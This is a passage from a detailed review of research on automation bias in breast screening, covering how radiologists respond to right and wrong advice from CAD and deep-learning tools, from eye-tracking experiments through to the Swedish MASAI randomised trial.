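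The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the decisions made without CAD and one to those made with it. Each estimates the probability, *p*, that a reader of ability *s* recalls a woman whose cancer has difficulty *d*, by predicting the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), from a sum of terms. The possible terms included squares and cubes of the two transformed scores, and products of the two, which let the effect of difficulty vary with ability. A computer added or removed one term at a time and kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity.

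The impact of CAD is the difference between the two fitted probabilities:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p* with CAD − *p* without CAD

The largest estimated drop on the fitted surface was for one of the best readers (*s* = 0.758) and a cancer that half of all readers missed. The chance of a recall fell from 73.5% without CAD to 51.0% with it, an impact of −0.225. The largest estimated rise was for a reader of below-average ability (*s* = 0.510) and an easier cancer (*d* = 0.28). The chance of a recall rose from 66.3% to 75.0%, an impact of +0.087.

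To check the models against the actual decisions, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 less able readers gained 0.016 in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), while the six most able readers lost 0.145 on the 15 harder ones (0.034 to 0.257). The first group made about 32 more correct recalls in nearly 2,000 decisions, and the second made about 13 fewer in 89. The six had correctly recalled 36 of those 89 without CAD, so they lost over a third of their correct recalls.

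The analysis was exploratory. The researchers chose the 0.65 cutoff after looking at a plot of the estimated impact, so the confidence intervals make the result look more certain than it is. Taylor's team had analysed the same trial and found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently.

The six may also have been partly lucky. They were the best of 50 on one set of readings, and people selected this way usually do worse the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have mattered much, because a reader's ability was only weakly related to her sensitivity without CAD. That isn't entirely convincing, since the ability score includes sensitivity without CAD. A better argument is that if luck were the only cause, the six should have fallen towards the other 44, who recalled 29% of the harder cancers without CAD, but not below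 them. With CAD, the six recalled about 26%, but the difference is too small to settle the matter.

The 2008 study of individual features reduced this problem by calculating ability and difficulty from both sets of readings. Alberdi and colleagues still estimated that CAD made the best 10 to 20% of readers more likely to misjudge cancerous features of moderate difficulty. CAD had prompted those features correctly, so missing prompts cannot have caused all of the harm. The team suggested that prompts might mainly distract the best readers, or that these readers might have seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a marginal feature made them less suspicious of it.

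Research elsewhere is divided on whether skill protects people from an aid's mistakes. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes an experiment with spelling and grammar checkers in which more skilled users suffered more when the software failed to flag an error. But *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites a study by Hupse and colleagues in which more experienced mammogram readers relied less on CAD.

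### Changing the prompts and warning the reader

Other researchers found similar effects in experiments that avoided the main weakness of the London comparison between two groups. Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read digitised mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts whose error rates the researchers had altered. According to the handbook chapter, the radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate. Because the researchers controlled the prompts, differences between readers or cases are unlikely to explain this result.

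Taplin and colleagues asked 19 radiologists to read 341 mammograms twice, with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists found more of the visible cancers that it marked, but were less likely to identify a visible mass as cancer if CAD had not marked it. Because the cancers were visible and the same radiologists read them both ways, the result can't be due to invisible cancers or a difference between groups. Lehman and colleagues cited this study when some American radiologists appeared to find fewer cancers with CAD. Taplin's team concluded that radiologists should trust their own judgment first, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*.

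Kunar and Watson tested whether such advice works. They ran three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 people who had no medical training. After a short lesson with examples, the participants searched mammograms for masses that the researchers had pasted into some of the images. CAD cues appeared as red boxes at the same time as the image. When there was a mass, the box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared somewhere else 20% of the time and was absent 20% of the time. A quarter of the normal images also had a box.

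In the first experiment, half of the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half read that it could cause them to miss one. What they read made no difference, and both groups missed the most cancers when the box was in the wrong place. They were also more likely then to call a cancer benign after finding it, which fits the idea that people treat a finding outside the box as harmless. Kunar had seen this in some, but not all, of her earlier experiments.

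In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes and told the other to ignore them because they were often wrong. When the box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though the evidence for the difference in misses was weak (P = 0.04). The groups did equally well when the box was in the right place. Even the warned group did worse with a wrong box than with a correct one.

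Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. In the third experiment only 10% did, and the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In real screening about one woman in 200 has cancer, so a warning may do little to prevent misses, which are the more serious error. The experiments also had no group with neutral instructions, so the difference in the second one might mean that warnings help, or that telling people to use CAD makes them rely on it too much. Both are plausible, and clinics that have just bought the software are likely to be encouraged to use it.

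Untrained students are also poor substitutes for radiologists. In the second experiment they spent less than two seconds per image on average, and they had no experience of cancer to help them judge whether the box was right. But researchers can recruit enough of them to vary one thing at a time. In an earlier experiment that Kunar and Watson cite, participants missed fewer cancers when the cue appeared after they had searched the image than when it was there from the start. This supports the original rule that the reader should look first.

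## Experiments with wrong advice from deep-learning tools

Deep-learning tools usually give readers a score or category as well as a mark, often during their first reading of the images. To study how readers respond when this advice is wrong, some researchers have invented or altered a tool's output, and others have chosen cases that a real tool got wrong.

### Suggestions from a simulated tool

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were simulated. Each suggestion was a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its main categories run from 1, for a normal mammogram, to 5, for one highly suggestive of cancer.

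The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow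 suggestions that were too high. Their average score for this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, because both percentages come from readings with advice. If the radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The comparison does not include readings without advice, so it cannot show how much of the fall was harm. Each radiologist also saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

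Choosing the wrong category does not always affect the patient's care. For example, a radiologist might confuse categories 1 and 2, but both mean that she needs no further tests.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how often such advice misleads them in screening. The tool was wrong far more often than real tools are, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of the effect that Dratsch and colleagues saw may therefore be the ordinary deference people show to any confident second opinion.

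### Advice before or after the reader's own judgment

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan ran with a real program. Six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They read them first without the program, then with its recommendations, and then with the recommendations and heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, so that they were wrong but still plausible.

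The radiologists saw some recommendations before making a decision and others only afterwards. When they saw altered, incorrect advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after deciding, they changed a correct judgment to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

Reading first therefore made a difference of only four readings in 180, and it may have given even less protection than that. Neighbouring categories are easy to confuse, so some of the 65 decisions that matched the wrong advice would probably have been wrong without it, whereas the 61 were all changes from right to wrong.

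This seems to contradict the experiments with cues, in which searching first did help, as *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also points out. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, after searching an image, participants missed fewer cancers if they always saw the cues than if they could choose whether to check them. Searching first also had a small drawback, because participants missed 11% of correctly cued cancers, compared with 6% when the cues were there from the start.

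The results may differ because the studies gave different kinds of advice. Participants in the cue experiments had to find something, and a mark already on the image can end a search early. Pesapane's radiologists received an opinion about how suspicious the mammogram was. Reading the mammogram before seeing the advice keeps the advice from affecting the search, but a radiologist can still change her interpretation afterwards. The old rule against withdrawing a recall on the software's advice would have prevented some of these changes. This explanation is a guess, and six radiologists are too few to test it.

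The team nevertheless recommends that radiologists read unaided first and record their impression. In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, Pesapane calls this the easiest protection available against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own experiment gives little support for that claim, but a record of the first impression would at least let a clinic see how often the advice changes a radiologist's mind and whether the changes are improvements.

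### Heatmaps as a remedy

The heatmaps in the third session showed which parts of the image had most influenced the program's result. The team made them with a method called Grad-CAM. A deep-learning program converts an image into many coarse maps, each showing where a pattern it has learned appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the result would change if each map became slightly stronger. It then adds the maps together, giving more weight to those with more influence, and displays the total as colours over the mammogram.

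With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 readings (17.8%) when it came first, and gave up a correct judgment in 31 of 180 (17.2%) when it came second. Both rates were about half what they had been without heatmaps. The two least experienced radiologists improved the most, with their error rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first, while the two most experienced still went wrong in about one case in six. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, the radiologists were 90.1% accurate with the program and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% alone.

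The order of the sessions could explain some or all of the fall. The design was "fully crossed", meaning that every radiologist read every case in every condition, but the heatmaps always came last. By then each radiologist had seen every mammogram twice and worked through 200 recommendations, 60 of them altered, so they might have remembered some cases or learned to trust the program less. If half of the radiologists had used the heatmaps in the second session and half in the third, the team could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from that of practice.

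Practice may be only part of the explanation. The month-long gaps would have made individual cases harder to remember, and the altered advice was plausible enough to go unnoticed. In the 2004 London experiment, some experienced readers did not notice that CAD was failing on most of the cancers.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When the advice came first, the odds of following it were 0.38 times as high with heatmaps as without in the raw counts, but 0.56 times as high in the team's adjusted statistical model (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). An odds ratio of 0.56 would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%, a useful improvement but well short of halving.

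A more basic difficulty is that the researchers created the errors by changing the category the program had assigned. If the heatmap still reflected the program's original analysis, as seems likely, it could contradict the altered category. A radiologist might have seen a bright patch over a suspicious mass next to a category that implied the mass was harmless. When a program makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may well agree with the wrong category. If the program overlooks a cancer completely, the heatmap is unlikely to highlight it.

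Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can make clinicians trust a program more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Pesapane writes that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the program relied on but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. According to the captions in RSNA's press release, the simulated tool in the 2023 experiment already had a heatmap, which radiologists could switch off. They still misread most of the mammograms for which the tool made wrong suggestions.

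Another possible remedy is to warn radiologists when the tool is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues presented at a radiology conference. The system sorts cases into those where a positive result is reliable, those where a negative result is reliable, and uncertain ones, for which it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

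Gains this large call for caution. Specificity and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the study doesn't establish that radiologists became better at telling cancers from normal cases. The radiologists may partly have become more willing to recall patients, or the study may have been too small to detect the other changes. Bahl said larger studies were needed. The approach also depends on the tool reporting low confidence for the cancers it misses. If it labels them normal with high confidence, the reader will have more reason to dismiss them.

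### Where readers look

The London researchers could not tell whether readers overlooked unmarked cancers or saw them and decided they were harmless. Two later teams used eye trackers, which record where on the image a reader's gaze rests and for how long. Each pause is called a fixation.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists from ten institutions read 150 screening mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the women had cancer.

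| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |

The radiologists distinguished cancers from normal cases better with the tool, although the changes in sensitivity and specificity could each have been due to chance. They took about as long as they did without it, but spent more of that time on the lesion and looked at less of the rest of the breast. They did not reach the lesion any sooner, so the tool seems to have kept them looking at it longer after they found it.

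Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, which is fair when the tool has marked the cancer. But if the cancer is somewhere else, looking at less of the breast makes it easier to miss, and an average over all 75 cancers can hide such losses. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She also warned that relying too much on wrong advice could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk relatively low because the tools perform about as well as radiologists.

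For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues chose many cases on which Lunit's commercial tool had failed. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and given false prompts for 14 of the 20 women without cancer. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the 60 cases, then read them again six weeks later with the tool.

| Cases | Number | Median share correct without the tool | Median share correct with the tool |
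|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the tool missed | 14 | 71% | 39% |
| Women without cancer who had false prompts | 14 | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader recalled about ten when reading alone and five or six with the tool. The abstract does not give the readers' sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the tool marked, so it doesn't show whether gains there made up for this loss.

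Readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women with false prompts, although they should have recalled more if they were following the prompts. One likely reason is that each prompt came with a score, and a low score could reassure a reader. The tool displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three prompts that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool. CAD prompts could not reassure readers in this way because they gave little or no indication of how suspicious a spot was.

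The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general. Between the two rounds, the odds of a recall fell by a factor of about 3.9 for the cancers the tool missed and 2.4 for the healthy women with false prompts. If a general shift reduced everyone's odds by a factor of 2.4, it would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. The missing prompts would then account for the other 12 points of the 32-point drop. This is a rough calculation from medians, and the tool may have caused the general shift as well. But because the unaided round always came first, some of the change could be due to reading the same cases twice.

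The eye tracking showed much smaller changes. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. Their fixations were also slightly shorter in one group of cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. According to AuntMinnie, these were the missed cancers, but according to the researchers' abstract, they were the false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the full paper that agrees with the abstract, describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

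Taib and colleagues think that readers missed cancers because they searched less. Pesapane goes further and says that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. That seems too strong. Over a 25-second reading, the difference between 0.47 and 0.44 fixations per second is less than one fixation, yet the median reader's sensitivity almost halved. It is at least as likely that readers looked at many of these cancers and then dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

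Averages over a whole case cannot show which of the two explanations is right. Researchers who study eye movements usually divide missed cancers into those the reader never looked at, those she looked at only briefly, and those she studied and then dismissed. Applying this division to the 14 cancers that the tool missed would test the explanations more directly.

### When the advice still pays

Even a large loss on the cancers that a tool misses can be worth accepting if the tool misses few and helps with the rest. Let *p* be the share of cancers that the tool marks, *g* the gain in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* the loss on the others. The overall change in sensitivity is

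*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

The tool therefore increases the number of cancers found only if

*g* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × *l*

The next table applies this to a loss of 32 percentage points, the fall in median sensitivity that Taib and colleagues observed.

| Share of cancers that the tool marks | Found alone but missed with the tool, per 1,000 cancers | Gain needed on marked cancers to break even |
|---|---|---|
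| 95% | 16 | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 32 | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 64 | 8.0 points |
| 70% | 96 | 13.7 points |
| 65% (as in Taib and colleagues' test set) | 112 | 17.2 points |

The gain from correct prompts cannot exceed the share of marked cancers that readers miss on their own. In the London trial, readers without CAD missed 14% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly. If the same were true of a tool that marks 70% of cancers, readers would have to act on almost every useful prompt to offset the harm from cancers the tool fails to mark. With a tool that marks 90%, they would need to act on about a quarter of the useful prompts.

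The formula also shows that the two eye-tracking studies could both be right about the effect of the advice. Gommers and colleagues measured an average gain in sensitivity of 5.5 points. If their tool had marked 90% of the cancers and readers' sensitivity had fallen by 32 points on the rest, a gain of 9.7 points on the marked cancers would have produced that average. The studies' results could differ because one mostly tested cases the tool got right, while the other included many it got wrong.

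A Swedish experiment gives a more realistic example of a net loss. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had been diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, including two of the researchers, shared the double reading and the discussion of suspicious cases. Six weeks later they repeated the process with Lunit's tool. The researchers did not select cases on which the tool failed, and they used a threshold that another study had chosen to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

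At that threshold, the tool alone flagged 261 of the 379 cancers (69%). The radiologists recalled 307 of the cancers without the tool and 284 with it. Using the tool, they found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found. They also recalled fewer healthy women with the tool, 53 instead of 124.

Suppose that all 39 lost cancers were among the 118 that the tool had not flagged, and that all 16 new ones were among the 261 that it had. Detection would then have fallen by 33 percentage points for the unflagged cancers, close to the figure from the British experiment, and risen by 6 points for the flagged ones. It would have had to rise by 15 points for the flagged cancers to offset the loss.

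After seeing the tool's output, the individual readers changed 168 decisions from suspicious to not suspicious, and six the other way. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. Readers were more likely to give up a suspicion based on subtle distortion of the breast tissue than one based on microcalcifications. With the tool, they found 15 fewer invasive cancers up to 15 mm across and six fewer larger ones.

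Readers had good reason to take the tool seriously. It flagged 69% of the cancers but only 4% of the healthy women, so a flag multiplied the odds of cancer by about 17. If a woman had a 10% chance of cancer, a flag would raise it to about 66%, whereas a CAD prompt would raise it only to 12%. Without a flag, her chance would fall to about 3.5%, much as it would without a CAD prompt. As with CAD, though, a negative result may be less reassuring when a cancer would be hard to see.

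Even uncritically following a tool can improve results. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* used mammograms from Victoria, Australia, to simulate different ways of combining readers with AI. Automation bias made results worse in a programme with several readers but improved them for a single reader, as would be expected if the tool is better than one reader but worse than several. An American radiologist who reads alone may therefore gain more from deferring to the tool than a European programme would.

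The break-even figures are only illustrative, and the loss of 32 points is their weakest part. It is the difference between two medians for ten readers and 14 cancers, and the readers found most of those cancers when working alone. The possible loss is smaller for readers who usually miss the same cancers as the tool, because a reader who would have found only 20% of the tool's misses cannot lose 32 points on them.

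The loss may also grow with *p*, if readers rely more on a better tool. The table holds the loss constant, but nobody has shown that it is. The table also leaves out false alarms. A screening programme might accept a tool that finds slightly fewer cancers if it spares many healthy women further tests, or reject one that finds more cancers but greatly increases recalls.

Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should minimise missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts. They also advise against increasing the number of prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict unless the program becomes more accurate, because lowering its threshold for prompting reduces missed cancers but adds prompts.

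### From test sets to screening

Radiologists read mammograms differently when a test set contains a great deal of cancer. The Swedish researchers could measure this because they knew what the original radiologists had decided about the same mammograms in ordinary screening. Those radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the experiment, reading without AI, recalled 81% and cleared only 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the experiment gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and became more willing to recall. These radiologists also had no earlier images to compare.

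This makes the loss of 23 cancers harder to interpret. The radiologists had found some of them while recalling a third of healthy women, which no screening programme would allow. The tool's threshold was set for ordinary screening, and using it brought their decisions closer to normal practice. They still found 284 cancers with the tool, compared with the original radiologists' 232. Judged against the original decisions, the tool would seem to have done no harm. The British readers also recalled women readily. Without the tool, the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women with false prompts, although the researchers had chosen these cases because the tool had got them wrong, and the mammograms may have looked unusually suspicious.

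Reliance could also be worse in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare. People miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe noted in comments on Gommers and colleagues' study (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). A reader who rarely finds a cancer may be more willing to accept a tool's rating of a mammogram as normal.

The high error rates also have mixed effects. Dratsch's simulated tool and Pesapane's altered program were both wrong in 30% of the test cases, and Lunit's tool had missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' set. Readers would face wrong advice far less often in practice, but the high rates may also give them more chance to notice the errors and become sceptical. In a clinic, a reader might use a tool for months before seeing it make an obvious mistake, so she might follow it more readily when it does. The British readers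 had little experience of working with AI, so their results cannot show how much they would rely on it after years of use.

In an editorial on the British study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that radiologists used to a tool that works well might not notice if an update to the tool or the mammography machine made the tool less accurate. Hall reports that she recommended regularly testing each clinic's tool on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients. Such tests would show when the tool had started to miss more cancers, but a clinic would have to test its readers as they used the tool to find out how many of those cancers they would also miss.

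## The Swedish randomised trial of deep-learning support

Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues avoided the problems of test sets by testing a deep-learning tool in Sweden's national screening programme. Their Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI support or to the usual double reading.

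### One reader or two

The tool was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Some of these showed cancers that radiologists had overlooked, the kind that the London group wanted software to find.

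Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also flagged the top 1% (about 9.8 and above) as extra high risk. The table shows the results for women whose examinations were read with AI support, among the first 80,000 women in the trial.

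| Score | Readers | Marks on the images | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, not extra high | Two | Yes | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, extra high | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 | 278 |

Readers saw the score from the start, both in their list of examinations and on the monitor. They turned on the marks only after they had read the images. Each mark had a score for its region. The trial therefore combined concurrent use of the score with second-reader use of the marks. Readers had instructions to recall every woman in the extra-high group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

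Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read. All but two had more than five years' experience. When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as was usual in the region. Readers could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

R2 had written its instructions to stop radiologists from being reassured by the software. Lång and colleagues instead wrote that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

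This is a sensible use of evidence if the scores are good. An average mammogram without a CAD prompt had about a fifth of the usual risk of cancer. In MASAI, the rate of cancers found in the group scoring 1 to 7 was about a thirtieth of the overall rate. But that figure includes only the cancers that readers found, and they knew the scores. If a low score led a reader to overlook a cancer, the low-risk group would look safer than it was. In earlier studies that applied the same version of Transpara to old mammograms, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers. Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, so the gap partly reflects the limits of mammography, but it still suggests that, as with CAD, a low score is less reassuring for the cancers that readers tend to miss.

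### Less reading and more cancers

The first analysis, published in August 2023, was a safety check. Detection might have fallen because most women in the AI group had only one reader. The team could have stopped the trial if detection in that group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with double reading. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052), and Sánchez notes that the team reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the double-reading group, a reduction of 44.3%. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading at 50 examinations an hour.

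Two later papers covered the whole trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added those diagnosed in the following two years. Gommers had also led the Dutch eye-tracking experiment.

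| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (338 cancers) | 5.0 (262 cancers) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

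Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%) and recalled only seven more healthy women. No large study of CAD had shown a comparable increase in detection with so few extra recalls.

The gain also seems to have grown during the trial, from 20% in the first analysis. Subtracting the first analysis's counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers detected with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women, a gain of almost 60%. Chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two periods, and part of the change came from a lower detection rate in the control group. But Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the tool and come to trust it more as they heard which recalled women turned out to have cancer.

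That feedback was one-sided. A radiologist soon learned when a high score had led her to a cancer, but she might not find out for two years that a low score had led her to miss one. Lång and colleagues warned in 2023 that good results could lead to over-reliance over time. Many Swedish regions have since begun using AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial enrolled women for 20 months, so it cannot show how radiologists in those regions will read mammograms after several years of using it.

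### Interval cancers as a test of reliance

Suppose Transpara gives a score of 3 to the mammogram of a woman with a faint cancer. The only radiologist who reads it knows the score, and may look less carefully or dismiss a doubtful shadow that the software has not marked. If she misses the cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and the cancer appears in neither the detection rate nor the recall rate. It becomes an interval cancer if it causes symptoms before the woman's next screen. Harmful reliance would raise the number of interval cancers, even in a trial where the tool helped radiologists find many other cancers.

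Interval cancers also matter because they are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The team made them the trial's main outcome and followed the women for two years, twice as long as the American CAD studies did.

The final analysis was a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin researchers choose in advance. The MASAI team chose 20%, weighing the risk of extra interval cancers against the time radiologists would save. AI support would pass if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%.

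The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the new method passed the non-inferiority test. But the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The team had also planned to test whether AI was better than double reading on this outcome. The data do not establish that it was, because chance alone could easily produce the observed difference (P = 0.41).

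The trial passed narrowly. By the method Hernström and colleagues describe, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval just past 1.20. The trial would then have failed to rule out the harm it was designed to rule out, though it would not have shown that AI was harmful.

Publicity for the trial was less careful. The Lancet's press release, reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), said that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. The release also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). Chance could also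 produce this difference, and Gommers and colleagues presented it only as a description of the data.

Reliance may still have caused some misses, because the fall in interval cancers is a net figure. In a hypothetical case, AI support could have helped readers find 30 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers, while low scores reassured them into missing 19 others. The total would still have fallen by the observed 11. The count also excludes missed cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screen.

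The count of interval cancers also includes cancers in both groups that readers could not reasonably have been expected to find, which makes a change in readers' behaviour harder to see. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If that held in the control group, only 19 to 28 of its 93 interval cancers would have done so.

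Even with these limits, MASAI is the best evidence so far that deep-learning advice can be used in real screening without serious net harm. If reassurance led these readers to miss as many cancers as it seemed to make the British readers miss in Taib's experiment, other gains must have roughly offset the loss.

### Effects that the trial cannot separate

In the AI group, most examinations had one reader instead of two. Readers knew the AI score before they looked at the images, could turn on the AI's marks afterwards, and had instructions to recall the extra-high group. The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

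Large gains may not depend on triage. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two readers used the AI on every examination. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, the study found 8.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and any examination above a set score went to a consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues report gains of only 4 to 5% from that study and a Hungarian one when AI took the place of a second reader.

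One possible reason is that advice helps more when readers have it while they read. But ScreenTrustCAD used different software, and neither study randomly assigned women to AI or double reading. Hernström and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them.

The recall figures are direct evidence that readers did not simply obey the tool. Readers recalled only 38.9% of the extra-high examinations, although the instructions told them to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 from that group, of whom 136 had cancer.

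Lång and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that the scores and marks had not introduced harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed. That rate is relevant to commission errors but not to omission errors, which do not affect false positives. Even for commission errors the argument is incomplete, since the team expected low scores to prevent some false alarms, and this reduction could have offset extra false alarms among mammograms with high scores.

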